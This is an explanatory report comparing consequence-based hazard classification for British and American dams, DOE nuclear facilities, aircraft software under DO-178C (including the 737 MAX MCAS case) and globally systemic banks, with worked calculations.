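The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, considers that level broadly acceptable. Balmforth argues that a cutoff below 0.001 expected deaths per failure could therefore be overcautious. Setting the cutoff at 0.001 would remove about a quarter of England's high-risk reservoirs from that class.

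The weak point in this calculation is the assumed 1-in-1,000 chance of failure. If the dam were cracked and had a 1-in-50 chance of failing, the person's risk would be 1 in 50,000, twenty times the acceptable level. Removing the reservoir from the high-risk class would also remove the routine inspections that might find the crack. Brinded and colleagues similarly opposed moving the boundary to save money, because some of the reservoirs released from the class might exceed the acceptable risk.

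### The four-class proposal

After Balmforth's review, the British and Welsh governments commissioned a new classification. Shaw, French and Morgan describe its development in *Developing a new hazard classification for Reservoir Safety in England and Wales*. The owners, engineers and officials consulted liked the idea of classifying by risk, but many dams from before 1900 have no detailed construction records, which makes their chance of failure hard to estimate. Most preferred to classify by consequence and deal with risk in each reservoir's safety management.

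The team tested several sets of class boundaries. One had a separate class for reservoirs whose failure would kill at least 1,000 people on average. So few reservoirs qualified that the class would have made them easier for an attacker to identify, and the team preferred a top threshold of 100 deaths. It also rejected a class for 0.1 to 100 deaths because it would have put over half of the reservoirs under the same rules.

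The researchers finished in March 2025 and proposed four classes, with Class 1 the most hazardous. According to the Environment Agency, the classification combines three factors:

- **Hazard potential**, based on the dam's height and the reservoir's volume.
- **Risk to life**, measured by the average number of deaths if the dam fails.
- **Property damage** from the flood.

Despite the word "risk", none of these includes the probability that the dam fails. For the first factor, Shaw and colleagues considered a formula from French dam regulations:

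height² × √volume

A dam 10 metres high that holds 250,000 cubic metres scores 100 × 500 = 50,000. Doubling the height raises the score to 200,000, while doubling the volume raises it only to about 71,000. The formula matched the expected deaths better than height or volume alone, and it can help with smaller reservoirs that don't yet have a flood model. But it is only a proxy, because the number of people that dams of similar height could kill varies enormously depending on where people live.

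Under the proposals in Taylor's letter, owners of Class 1 reservoirs would have more duties than owners of high-risk reservoirs do now, and Class 4 would have fewer mandatory requirements than the current system. None of this is law yet, so the existing high-risk test still applies. Taylor had hoped for legislation in 2027 or 2028. In May 2025 the reform's organisers expected to consult the public that autumn, according to Natural Resources Wales' *Reservoir Safety Reform*. On 10 November 2026, the Environment Agency's *Reservoir Safety Reform Programme* still listed the consultation as planned for "later in 2026". Officials were reviewing the proposals to avoid disproportionate increases in water bills and farmers' costs.

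The Environment Agency's *Reservoir safety research strategy* (2026) still makes better estimates of probability a research priority, along with better estimates of consequence. Incidents are more common at earth dams and at dams built before 1900, and about 46% of incidents involve internal erosion, in which seeping water carries soil out of the dam. That is a reason to worry more about an old earth dam than a modern concrete one. But the average reservoir in England and Wales is over 130 years old, and earth or rock embankments hold back more than three quarters of reservoirs there, so judging by age and material alone would make a large share of them suspect.

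### How American agencies use probability

American federal agencies do estimate the probability of failure, one dam at a time. They keep the hazard classes and use the estimates to decide which dams to repair or study first. The Bureau of Reclamation relies on two numbers. *Annualized failure probability* is the chance that the dam fails in a given year, added up over all the ways it could fail. Annualized life loss, as before, weights each of those chances by the deaths that would follow:

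annualized failure probability = p₁ + p₂ + …

annualized life loss = (p₁ × deaths₁) + (p₂ × deaths₂) + …

The hypothetical ageing dam from the start of this report has 400 people in the village below it and a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year. It could fail in two ways. Internal erosion could break it with little warning and kill 60 people, or a flood could flow over the top after a longer warning and kill 16.

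| Way of failing | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance times deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal erosion | 0.0008 | 60 | 0.0480 |
| Flood over the top | 0.0002 | 16 | 0.0032 |
| Total | 0.0010 | | 0.0512 |

The Bureau's guideline values are an annualized failure probability of 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) and an annualized life loss of 0.001. These aren't legal limits, but above either value the Bureau sees a growing case for reducing the risk or studying it more closely. The Army Corps of Engineers uses the same two values. The village's dam is at ten times the guideline for failure and about fifty times the one for life loss.

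Engineers plot these estimates on a chart with the number of deaths along the bottom and the annual chance of failure up the side. Each step along either axis is a factor of ten. The guideline for failure probability is a horizontal line at 1 in 10,000. The guideline for life loss slopes downward because failures that would kill more people have to be less likely. It passes through 10 deaths at 1 in 10,000, 100 deaths at 1 in 100,000, and 1,000 deaths at 1 in a million. Each way the dam could fail gets its own point, so an engineer can see which one contributes most to the risk. For the village's dam, internal erosion accounts for 94% of the annualized life loss.

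Suppose the owner then adds a filter that stops soil from washing out, which cuts the chance of an erosion failure to 0.00001. The dam's annualized failure probability falls to 0.00021 and its annualized life loss to 0.0038, both still above the guidelines. A larger spillway then cuts the chance of a flood failure to 0.00002. This lowers the dam's failure probability to 0.00003 and its life loss to 0.00092, which is just inside the guideline for deaths.

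The British have a similar line on their charts. The Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. British reservoir guidance extends this to other death tolls, from one death at 1 in 100 to 1,000 deaths at 1 in 100,000. The British line allows ten times the probability that the American guideline does for the same number of deaths, but it marks where a risk becomes intolerable, while the American line marks where the case for action starts to strengthen. The filter alone would bring the village's dam within the British limit, but its owner would still have to reduce the risk further wherever reasonably practicable.

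These charts are least trustworthy for the dams that could kill the most people. The American guideline limits a dam whose failure would kill 1,000 people to a 1-in-a-million annual chance of failure, and no record of past failures is long enough to check such a number. The rarest floods are also hard to estimate. Balmforth reports that British floods have exceeded the supposed probable maximum by as much as 19%, and that even the latest rainfall simulations can't provide robust estimates of 1-in-10,000-year events. The Army Corps marks off a corner of its chart for failures that would kill more than 1,000 people but seem less likely than 1 in a million, and tells engineers to check that those dams also meet its essential engineering standards.

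Consequence still influences spending because in Britain, as in the United States, it determines the flood a dam must be designed to withstand. A British dam that endangers more than ten people must normally withstand the probable maximum flood, and one that endangers between one and ten must withstand a 10,000-year flood.

A rough probability estimate is more useful for ranking repairs than for deciding which dams to oversee. If the Bureau overestimates the danger at one dam, it may repair that dam too early and another too late, but engineers keep inspecting both and may discover the mistake. If a regulator exempts a dam from inspection because it underestimated the probability of failure, it may not discover the mistake until the dam fails.

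## Nuclear facilities classified by the radioactive material they hold

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories, classifies its nuclear facilities by the harm they would do if their radioactive material escaped. It starts from the amount of material in the building, which is simpler than the starting point for dams, where regulators have to work out where the water would go and who would be there.

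The Department of Energy's *Hazard* glossary entry, which repeats federal regulations, defines a hazard as a source of danger "without regard to the likelihood or credibility of accident scenarios or consequence mitigation". This definition excludes safeguards as well as probability, while Kaplan and Garrick's excludes only probability.

### The categories

The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categories* distinguishes three levels by how far the harm from an unmitigated release would reach. The last column of the table below shows how a facility qualifies for each level in practice. A *rem* is a unit of radiation dose, and *criticality* is an accidental nuclear chain reaction.

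| Category | Where a release could do significant harm | What puts a facility there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off the site | A large reactor, generally 20 megawatts of heat or more, or designation by a senior DOE official |
| 2 | Elsewhere on the site | A smaller reactor, a possible criticality, or enough material to give someone 1 rem just under 300 metres away |
| 3 | Only nearby | Enough material to give someone 10 rem at 30 metres |
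| Below 3 | Nowhere | Less material than that |

Category 1 has no threshold for the amount of material. DOE uses power as a proxy for reactors and relies on an official's judgement for all other facilities.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) calls for a "graded approach", in which the depth of the safety analysis matches the size of the hazard, among other factors. Operators of facilities in all three categories must write a safety analysis and set controls, though they may simplify parts of the work for category 3. Facilities below category 3 are exempt from these rules.

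### From an inventory to a category

The method comes from the Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018). It begins with a quick screening. The operator lists the radioactive isotopes in the building, using the largest amount the building will hold, and divides each amount by that isotope's *threshold quantity*, the amount that would be enough on its own to reach the category. The operator then adds up the results:

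sum of ratios = amount₁ ÷ threshold₁ + amount₂ ÷ threshold₂ + …

A facility belongs in a category if the amounts of each isotope it holds, divided by that isotope's threshold for the category, add up to 1 or more. Suppose a building holds 20 curies of plutonium-239 and 15,000 curies of caesium-137. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) The category 2 thresholds are 67.6 and 20,800 curies, so the sum is 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02, and the building is in category 2, although neither isotope alone would have put it there.

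The operator also checks whether the building holds enough material to sustain a chain reaction. For plutonium-239 in water, the limit is 450 grams, well below the 1,090 grams that make up 67.6 curies. A building with 500 grams is therefore in category 2 unless the operator can show that a chain reaction is impossible.

If the building falls below category 3, the process normally stops. Otherwise the operator may carry out a hazard analysis, which can change the category. The operator works out which accidents, such as a fire, could release the material, how much of it each could reach, and what share would get into the air. For each accident, the operator assumes every safeguard is absent.

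The operator can dismiss an accident during operations only if it is physically impossible or would take a long series of unlikely human errors that nobody would have a motive to make. The second condition is a rough judgement of likelihood, much like FEMA's exclusion of unrealistic dam failures. But under the 2018 standard, an operator should not dismiss a physically possible accident just because its estimated chance is below 1 in a million a year.

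### How a dose becomes a threshold

A threshold quantity is the answer to a calculation that starts from a dose and works back to the amount of material in the building:

threshold = dose ÷ (release fraction × dilution × breathing rate × dose per unit inhaled)

The *release fraction* is the share of the material that escapes into the air as particles small enough to inhale. Dilution is how much the plume has spread out by the time it reaches someone.

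For plutonium-239 in category 2, the Department of Energy's figures work out as follows:

1. The dose is 1 rem, or 0.01 sieverts in international units. In its most harmful form, plutonium-239 gives about 0.00012 sieverts for each becquerel inhaled (one decay per second). A person therefore has to inhale about 83 becquerels, or 2.25 billionths of a curie.
2. The dilution factor is 0.0001 seconds per cubic metre, and the person breathes 0.000333 cubic metres of air a second. Multiplied together, these mean that the person inhales about one part in 30 million of whatever escapes. The building must therefore release 0.0676 curies.
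3. The release fraction is 0.001. For 0.0676 curies to escape, the building must hold 67.6 curies.

The category 3 threshold is lower, at 2.38 curies or 38 grams, even though it allows ten times the dose. This is because the dose is calculated at 30 metres, where the plume is 720 times as concentrated as at the category 2 distance.

These doses are small. One rem is a fifth of the annual limit for radiation workers in international guidelines from around 1980, and it would not make anyone visibly ill. FEMA puts a dam in its top class when its failure would probably kill someone, so DOE's threshold for category 2 is much more cautious.

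DOE's calculation also assumes a person just under 300 metres away, whether or not anybody works there. New houses outside the fence therefore do not move a building from category 3 to category 2, though they can raise a dam's category. The drawback is that the category is a poor guide to the total harm, since a building with 70 curies of plutonium-239 and one with 7,000 can both be in category 2.

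The thresholds also do not represent the physical worst case. DOE adapted them from those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear facilities and had assumed the person was 100 metres away in calm, stable air. DOE considered that weather too pessimistic for its purposes and chose a wind of 4.5 metres per second, which disperses the plume faster. It also moved the person further away because most of its category 2 facilities are much more than 100 metres from the site boundary.

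The release fractions are simplified too. DOE merged the commission's ten groups into four:

| Material | Share assumed to escape |
|---|---|
| Gases, such as tritium and krypton | All |
| Highly volatile or combustible, such as iodine | 50% |
| Semi-volatile, such as caesium | 1% |
| Everything else, including plutonium | 0.1% |

DOE concedes that some accidents with powders and liquids release far more than 0.1% of the material. It defends the figure as an average over a whole building, since one accident is unlikely to reach everything inside.

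### Which features count

In the final round of classification, the Department of Energy lets the operator take credit for the material's quantity, form, location and dispersibility, and for the energy available to spread it, but not for equipment or procedures that would prevent an accident or limit its effects.

| Feature | Credit? |
|---|---|
| The material is a solution instead of something that burns | Yes |
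| The material is split between buildings, and no single accident would make them interact | Yes |
| The material is in a tested sealed capsule or heavy-duty shipping package | Yes, if the container would survive the facility's accidents |
| Rules limit how much fissile material can enter the building | Yes, when ruling out a chain reaction |
| Filters would catch the particles | No |
| Staff would follow a safety procedure | No |

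The standard's example of form is phosphorus-32. The default release fraction is 0.5, because phosphorus can burn. In a water-based solution a fraction of 0.01 may be more appropriate, and the operator can adjust the threshold in proportion:

12 curies × 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 600 curies

The building can then hold fifty times as much before it reaches category 3, unless direct radiation from the material sets a lower limit. This distinction seems reasonable because a solution stays nonflammable during a power cut, whereas a ventilation fan can stop.

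The classification still depends partly on safeguards. A sealed capsule is a safeguard in the ordinary sense, and it gets credit because it has passed heat and impact tests. Under the standard, shipping packages without an outer protective layer should be protected from heat by the building's fire suppression system, so an active safety system helps keep material out of the count.

Safeguards receive full credit only after a facility has been categorized. In a record on advanced reactors, the Department of Energy (2026) limits the off-site dose from credible accidents to 25 rem after mitigation.

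### The dispute over the thresholds

In January 2021 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2021), a federal agency that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, sent DOE a staff report criticising its categories. DOE was letting operators choose among three documents: the original 1992 standard, the 2018 revision, and a directive from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme.

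The staff's main complaint was about lungs. How much harm an inhaled isotope does depends on its chemical form, because the body absorbs some forms more readily than others. DOE's two standards assume the most harmful form. NNSA used an international default meant for cases where nobody knows the form, which raised many of the category 2 thresholds:

| Isotope | 2018 standard (curies) | NNSA directive (curies) | Increase |
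|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 258,000 | 781,000 | 203% |
| Uranium-235 | 954 | 2,620 | 175% |
| Plutonium-238 | 73.7 | 176 | 139% |
| Plutonium-239 | 67.6 | 162 | 140% |

A building with 100 curies of plutonium-239 could therefore be in category 2 under one document and category 3 under another, if a chain reaction was impossible. The staff called NNSA's choice technically unjustified because DOE knows what forms of material its facilities hold. The Board advised DOE to stop using the directive.

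The 1992 thresholds for category 3 were based on whichever limit an isotope reached first, 10 rem to the whole body or 100 rem to a single organ, but the text of the 1992 standard mentioned only the whole-body dose. When DOE recalculated the thresholds for the 2018 standard, it left out the organ doses, which raised the category 3 threshold for many isotopes. The omission matters for plutonium, where the dose to bone is the stricter limit. An error in the category 3 threshold is more serious than one of the same size in the category 2 threshold, because a facility that drops below category 3 is exempt from the safety-analysis rules altogether.

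The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's staff also objected that the release fractions and weather assumptions might understate a real accident, and noted that DOE's own rules would not allow such figures in a full safety analysis. The 1992 standard gave operators a method for lowering a category when less material would escape than the default assumed, but none for raising it when more would. Under the 2018 standard, operators "should" also raise it in that case, but are not required to.

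DOE's averaging argument is weakest for a small facility. A laboratory with 30 grams of plutonium-239 powder in a single sealed workspace would be under the 38-gram threshold, so it would fall below category 3 at the first screening and wouldn't need the second round. But one fire could reach all of the powder. If 1% escaped instead of the assumed 0.1%, the right threshold would be 3.8 grams, and the laboratory would be well inside category 3. The staff's criticism looks right for cases like this, because the screening exempts facilities from the second round where assuming too low a release fraction could do the most damage.

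Facilities near the bottom boundary have been difficult to classify. New information raised doubts about whether two waste facilities, one at Hanford in Washington State and one at Los Alamos in New Mexico, belonged below category 3. According to the Board's staff, the lack of clear guidance delayed a resolution in both cases.

The Board had also asked DOE to require a single version of the standard. Under DOE's regulations, operators must categorize facilities in a way "consistent with" the 1992 document, and that wording allowed three documents to become acceptable. DOE kept the wording when it updated the regulations, the trade publication Exchange Monitor reported. The Board's recommendation and letter later prompted the Department of Energy (2023) to publish an analysis of possible changes to its requirements. But the Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1027-2018 Chg Notice 1* (2019) page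 still listed the 2018 standard as current in June 2026.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy now has its own version, *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2025). It assigns reactors to categories 1 and 2 by definition, so their operators can skip the rest of the process. It also lets operators leave small calibration sources out of the inventory, and gives them 90 days to renew the approved lifetime of an expired sealed source before they have to count it.

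The 2025 version also drops the sentence that rejected a cutoff at 1 in a million a year. Its introduction says that "no methodology was changed", and the standard keeps the two grounds for dismissing an accident, but it no longer contains an explicit objection to numerical cutoffs. It also adds a test of likelihood for ordinary industrial hazards, such as electrical wiring. Under the 2018 standard, operators had to consider such a hazard if it *could* start or contribute to a release. Now they have to consider it only if it can and is "likely" to. These small edits bring probability back into a method that defines hazard without it.

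In 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) reposted the 2018 standard with its text unchanged but changed the requirements that depend on a facility's category. *DOE O 420.1D* (2026), an order dated 5 August, requires a particular method of safety analysis for certain new non-reactor facilities in categories 1 to 3, unless the official who approves a facility's safety analysis accepts an alternative.

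### What the method needs

The Department of Energy (DOE) can classify a facility this way because operators can track the material inside. They can measure the plutonium in a building, record each delivery and refuse a shipment that would push the total over a threshold. The inventory also limits the possible harm, as DOE notes for advanced reactors, because an accident cannot release more material than the building holds.

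The method also depends on known physics and biology to convert curies to a dose. Scientists have measured how plumes spread, how much air people breathe and what plutonium does in the lungs. The numbers are still open to argument, but the Board's staff could trace the difference between 67.6 and 162 curies to a single assumption about lungs. A November 2026 proposal bases an AI hazard scale on DOE's categories, though it is far from clear what an AI model's inventory would be.

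## Aircraft software and the severity of failure

Aviation regulators start with what a system does on the aircraft and ask what would happen to the people on board if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. They can't rely on a measure of quantity, because a flight-control program has no physical inventory for an inspector to weigh.

Manufacturers list these possible *failure conditions* early in the design, before they have settled how to build the system, and grade each one by its effect. In the United States the grades come from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five:

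| Grade | Effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | At most an inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the pilots, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, significantly more work for the pilots, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
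| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, pilots too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries outside the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A failure's grade depends on its severity, not its likelihood, and determines the highest probability of that failure the FAA will accept. Similarly, a dam's hazard class determines the size of flood its spillway must handle, and bank regulators set extra capital requirements according to the damage a bank's collapse would do.

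Engineers calculate the probability as an average over every aircraft of the type, dividing the number of failures they predict over the fleet's life by the hours it will fly. The figure of 1 in a billion comes from older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, which divides a total of 1 in 10 million equally among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions. The figure is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of suffering a failure that rare.

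Under one FAA rule, probability hardly matters. Designers have to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Even a very reliable part needs a backup if the aircraft cannot survive without it.

### Software levels

The FAA uses the severity of a software failure to decide how thoroughly the developer must check the program. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA completed in 2011 with its European counterpart. It has five levels, and a program's level depends on the worst effect that its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate '78*). Each level has a list of objectives that the developer must meet. The counts below are from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

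| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The biggest increase is between levels D and C, where the developer has to start checking the detailed design as well as the finished program. Levels A and B have nearly the same objectives, but level A requires more demanding tests.

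Take ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the top of the wing after landing to destroy its lift. Suppose a program raises them if the pilots have armed them and either the wheels are carrying weight or the wheels are spinning. The manufacturer would work through this (simplified) function as follows:

1. **Failure condition.** The spoilers all rise while the aircraft is still fifty feet above the ground.
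2. **Grade.** The aircraft could not land safely, so the condition is catastrophic. Spoilers that failed to rise after landing might be only a major failure, but the worse effect decides the level.
3. **Equipment.** No single failure may cause the spoilers to rise in the air, and the combinations that could must have a probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less.
4. **Software.** The program is level A, and the developer has to meet all 71 objectives. The work includes tracing the program back to its requirements, testing it, and keeping records that an auditor can follow.

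Level A also requires a form of testing called *modified condition/decision coverage*, which Verifysoft's *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* lists among the level's requirements. The tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for the spoilers:

| Armed? | Weight on wheels? | Wheels spinning? | Spoilers should rise? |
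|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

At level B the first two tests would be enough, because the developer only has to show that the decision can come out both true and false. But if the programmer had reversed the wheel-speed check, so that the program treated stationary wheels as spinning, the program would pass the first two tests and fail the third. In flight, it would raise the spoilers as soon as the pilots armed them.

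### Why the standard sets no failure rate

The software part of this example didn't involve estimating how often the program would fail, partly because software doesn't wear out. Engineers can record how long pumps and circuit boards last, but a fault in a program is there from the first day and causes a failure only when a flight happens to produce the input that triggers it.

A tester could still run the program and count the failures. The trouble is the time this takes, which Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculate with a standard formula:

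expected test time = average hours between failures × failures observed ÷ copies on test

For a program that fails once in a billion hours, the wait for a single failure on one copy is:

1,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 114,155 years

Running ten copies at once would cut the testing time to about 11,400 years, and running 10,000 would cut it to about 11. Butler and Finelli think the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten copies. One failure is too few for a trustworthy estimate, so a real test would have to run even longer.

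A tester who sees no failures at all can't claim much either. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the program and watches it run without failure for *t₀* hours. The chance that it then runs for another *t* hours without failing is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 perfect hours, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. It would need to have already run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving a billion more. Someone who had strong grounds for trusting the program before the test could be more confident, but almost all of that confidence would come from those grounds.

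Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli looked at an experimental program that failed on 98% of its inputs at first and on fewer than 0.1% after programmers had removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 1 in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

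Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, the estimate that assumes independence would be more than 300 times too low, and a century of testing would probably not produce even one joint failure.

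RTCA had looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors but concluded, in a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, that no available method was trustworthy enough. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since explained what it uses instead of a number. In its response to comments on a rule change, it said that for development errors it translates "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A. Airbus had objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective, and EASA partially accepted the comment. The arithmetic applies to any very rare failure that only testing could reveal, so it is also relevant to estimating failure rates for AI models.

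### The Boeing 737 MAX

Classifying a system by the consequence of its failure depends on someone grading that failure correctly. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) reports that MCAS contributed to two crashes, Lion Air 610 in October 2018, which killed 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

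Boeing had graded an unintended movement by MCAS as major in normal flight, according to the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, which AirInsight quotes. Because of that grade, Boeing did not have to trace the effects of each component's failure or work backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, as it would have for a hazardous or catastrophic failure. The lower grade also meant that Boeing did not test MCAS's full movement or repeated activation in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' report on the investigation.

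During development, Boeing had increased the maximum angle by which MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The investigators found that this was much more than the original safety assessment had specified, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019). The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that the investigators also found that MCAS relied on a single sensor, and that the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a badly calibrated replacement. If Boeing had graded the failure as catastrophic, the FAA's rule against single failures would have prohibited the single-sensor design.

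The grade was too low largely because Boeing relied on the pilots to respond quickly. Following FAA guidance, it assumed they would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that the crews in both accidents had not reacted as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. The malfunction set off several alerts at once, and Boeing had not adequately considered how these would affect the pilots. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

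FEMA gives a dam's owner no credit for evacuation, and the Department of Energy gives no credit for staff who follow a safety procedure. Under a rule that strict, Boeing could not have used the pilots' response to justify a lower grade. But aviation regulators can hardly ignore pilots altogether, because many ordinary faults would seriously endanger an aircraft without them, and so many faults would get the top grade that it would no longer distinguish the most serious ones.

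The FAA still lets manufacturers count on the pilots' response when they grade the severity of a failure. In its 2024 guidance, it asks them to verify that pilots will recognize the problem and can reasonably be expected to deal with it in time, and to consider what happens if the pilots react late or not at all. It does not ask for the probability of pilot error, which it doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate. Once the manufacturer has made its case, the analysis assumes that the pilots respond successfully. The severity grade therefore still depends on a judgement about how likely the pilots are to succeed, though that judgement is nearly a yes or no.

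More checking of the MCAS code would probably not have prevented the crashes. The software was acting on a false reading, and the response Boeing had designed was dangerous. Holloway and Graydon note that DO-178C relies on a separate safety process and on the system's requirements. A developer can show at level A that a program meets its requirements even if those requirements are wrong.

### Whether more checking means fewer failures

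Even when a program is graded correctly, there is little direct evidence of how much the extra checks help. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that the industry has had decades to collect this evidence and mostly hasn't. For example, nobody routinely records how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turns out to be false. A level A program goes through more checks than a level C one, but no one can quantify how much less often it fails.

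A developer's good record doesn't supply the number either. In their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini work out how far to trust a method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, if the observer began with no opinion of it:

chance that the next project succeeds = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 20 successes, the estimated chance that the next program meets its target is 21 ÷ 22, or about 95%. That leaves roughly a 1-in-22 chance that it misses, and a regulator would want far more confidence in a flight-control system.

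Defenders of the standard can point out that investigators attributed no fatal airliner accident to a software error during the two decades or so when DO-178B, the previous edition, was in force. Backup systems and alert pilots deserve some of the credit for this good record. Defenders can also argue that a level is a way of allocating effort and doesn't have to be a measurement. If each check has some chance of catching a serious mistake, it makes sense to do the most checking where a mistake would kill the most people, even if nobody knows exactly how many mistakes the checking catches.

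I think that reply justifies the levels, but it doesn't justify treating level A as equivalent to 1 failure in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that careful checking is evidence that a program may have no faults, which is different from evidence that it fails at a particular very low rate. They would prefer regulators to state their level of confidence, even when the answer is uncomfortable.

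They also suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s took this approach. They did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developer claimed. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from a separate safety system.

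## Banks classified by the damage their collapse would do

When bank regulators rank the world's largest banks, they assume that a bank has collapsed and estimate how much damage this would do to everyone else. They don't start by listing the ways it could fail, as aviation engineers do with a system.

The ranking responds to the financial crisis that began in 2007, when several large banks failed or nearly failed, which harmed the wider economy and forced governments to intervene on a massive scale. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, designed the method. Each year the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, uses it to publish a list of *global systemically important banks*, or G-SIBs. Banks on the list must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses.

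The current standard, the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, measures a bank's importance by the impact of its failure "rather than the likelihood that a failure could occur". It uses two terms from lending: *probability of default* (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to repay, and *loss given default* (LGD), the amount the lender loses if that happens. The Committee wants each bank's score to represent LGD, which here means the loss to the world economy if the bank fails.

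Other rules already deal with the chance of failure by requiring every internationally active bank to hold capital in proportion to its own risks. But the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2013) explains that these rules don't fully cover the harm a collapse would do to outsiders, which a bank has little reason to consider when deciding how much risk to take. Investors who expect the government to rescue a bank also watch it less carefully, so it may take even more risk.

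### From balance sheet to score

The score has five categories, each worth 20%, with 13 indicators between them.

| Category | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad; liabilities abroad | 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms; debts to them; securities the bank has issued | 6.67% |
| Substitutability (how hard the bank would be to replace) | Assets held in custody for clients; payments | 6.67% |
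| | Underwriting of shares and bonds; trading volume | 3.33% |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale | 6.67% |

For each indicator, the Committee compares the bank with a sample made up mainly of the world's 75 largest banks:

indicator score = bank's amount ÷ total for the whole sample × 10,000

A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. Because size has a weight of one fifth, this adds 60 points to the bank's overall score. The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500, so that category can add at most 100 points.

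A bank needs about 130 points to join the list. Its score places it in a tier, which the Committee calls a *bucket*, and the bucket sets its extra capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. Risky loans count for more than safe ones in risk-weighted assets, so a bank's riskiness affects how much extra capital it needs but not its bucket. The last column shows how many banks are in each bucket on the list of 25 November 2026, as reported by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

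| Bucket | Score | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

The Committee keeps the top bucket, bucket 5, empty to discourage the largest bank from growing. If a bank reaches it, the Committee will add a sixth with a 4.5% surcharge. These percentages are minimums, and countries can demand more. Six American banks face higher surcharges at home, and the gap between the US and Basel requirements is the widest on record, according to *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026). Reforms at the Federal Reserve could narrow the gap.

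The bank in bucket 4 is JPMorgan Chase. If it had $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a round number for illustration, it would need at least $25 billion of extra capital. Jiron, Passmore and Werman (2021), in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, give its scores at the end of 2018, when it was in the same bucket. It scored 437 with the cap and 565 without it, which is enough to work out how dominant it was in the capped category:

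1. With the cap, substitutability added 100 points, so the other four categories added 437 − 100 = 337.
2. Without the cap, substitutability would have added 565 − 337 = 228.
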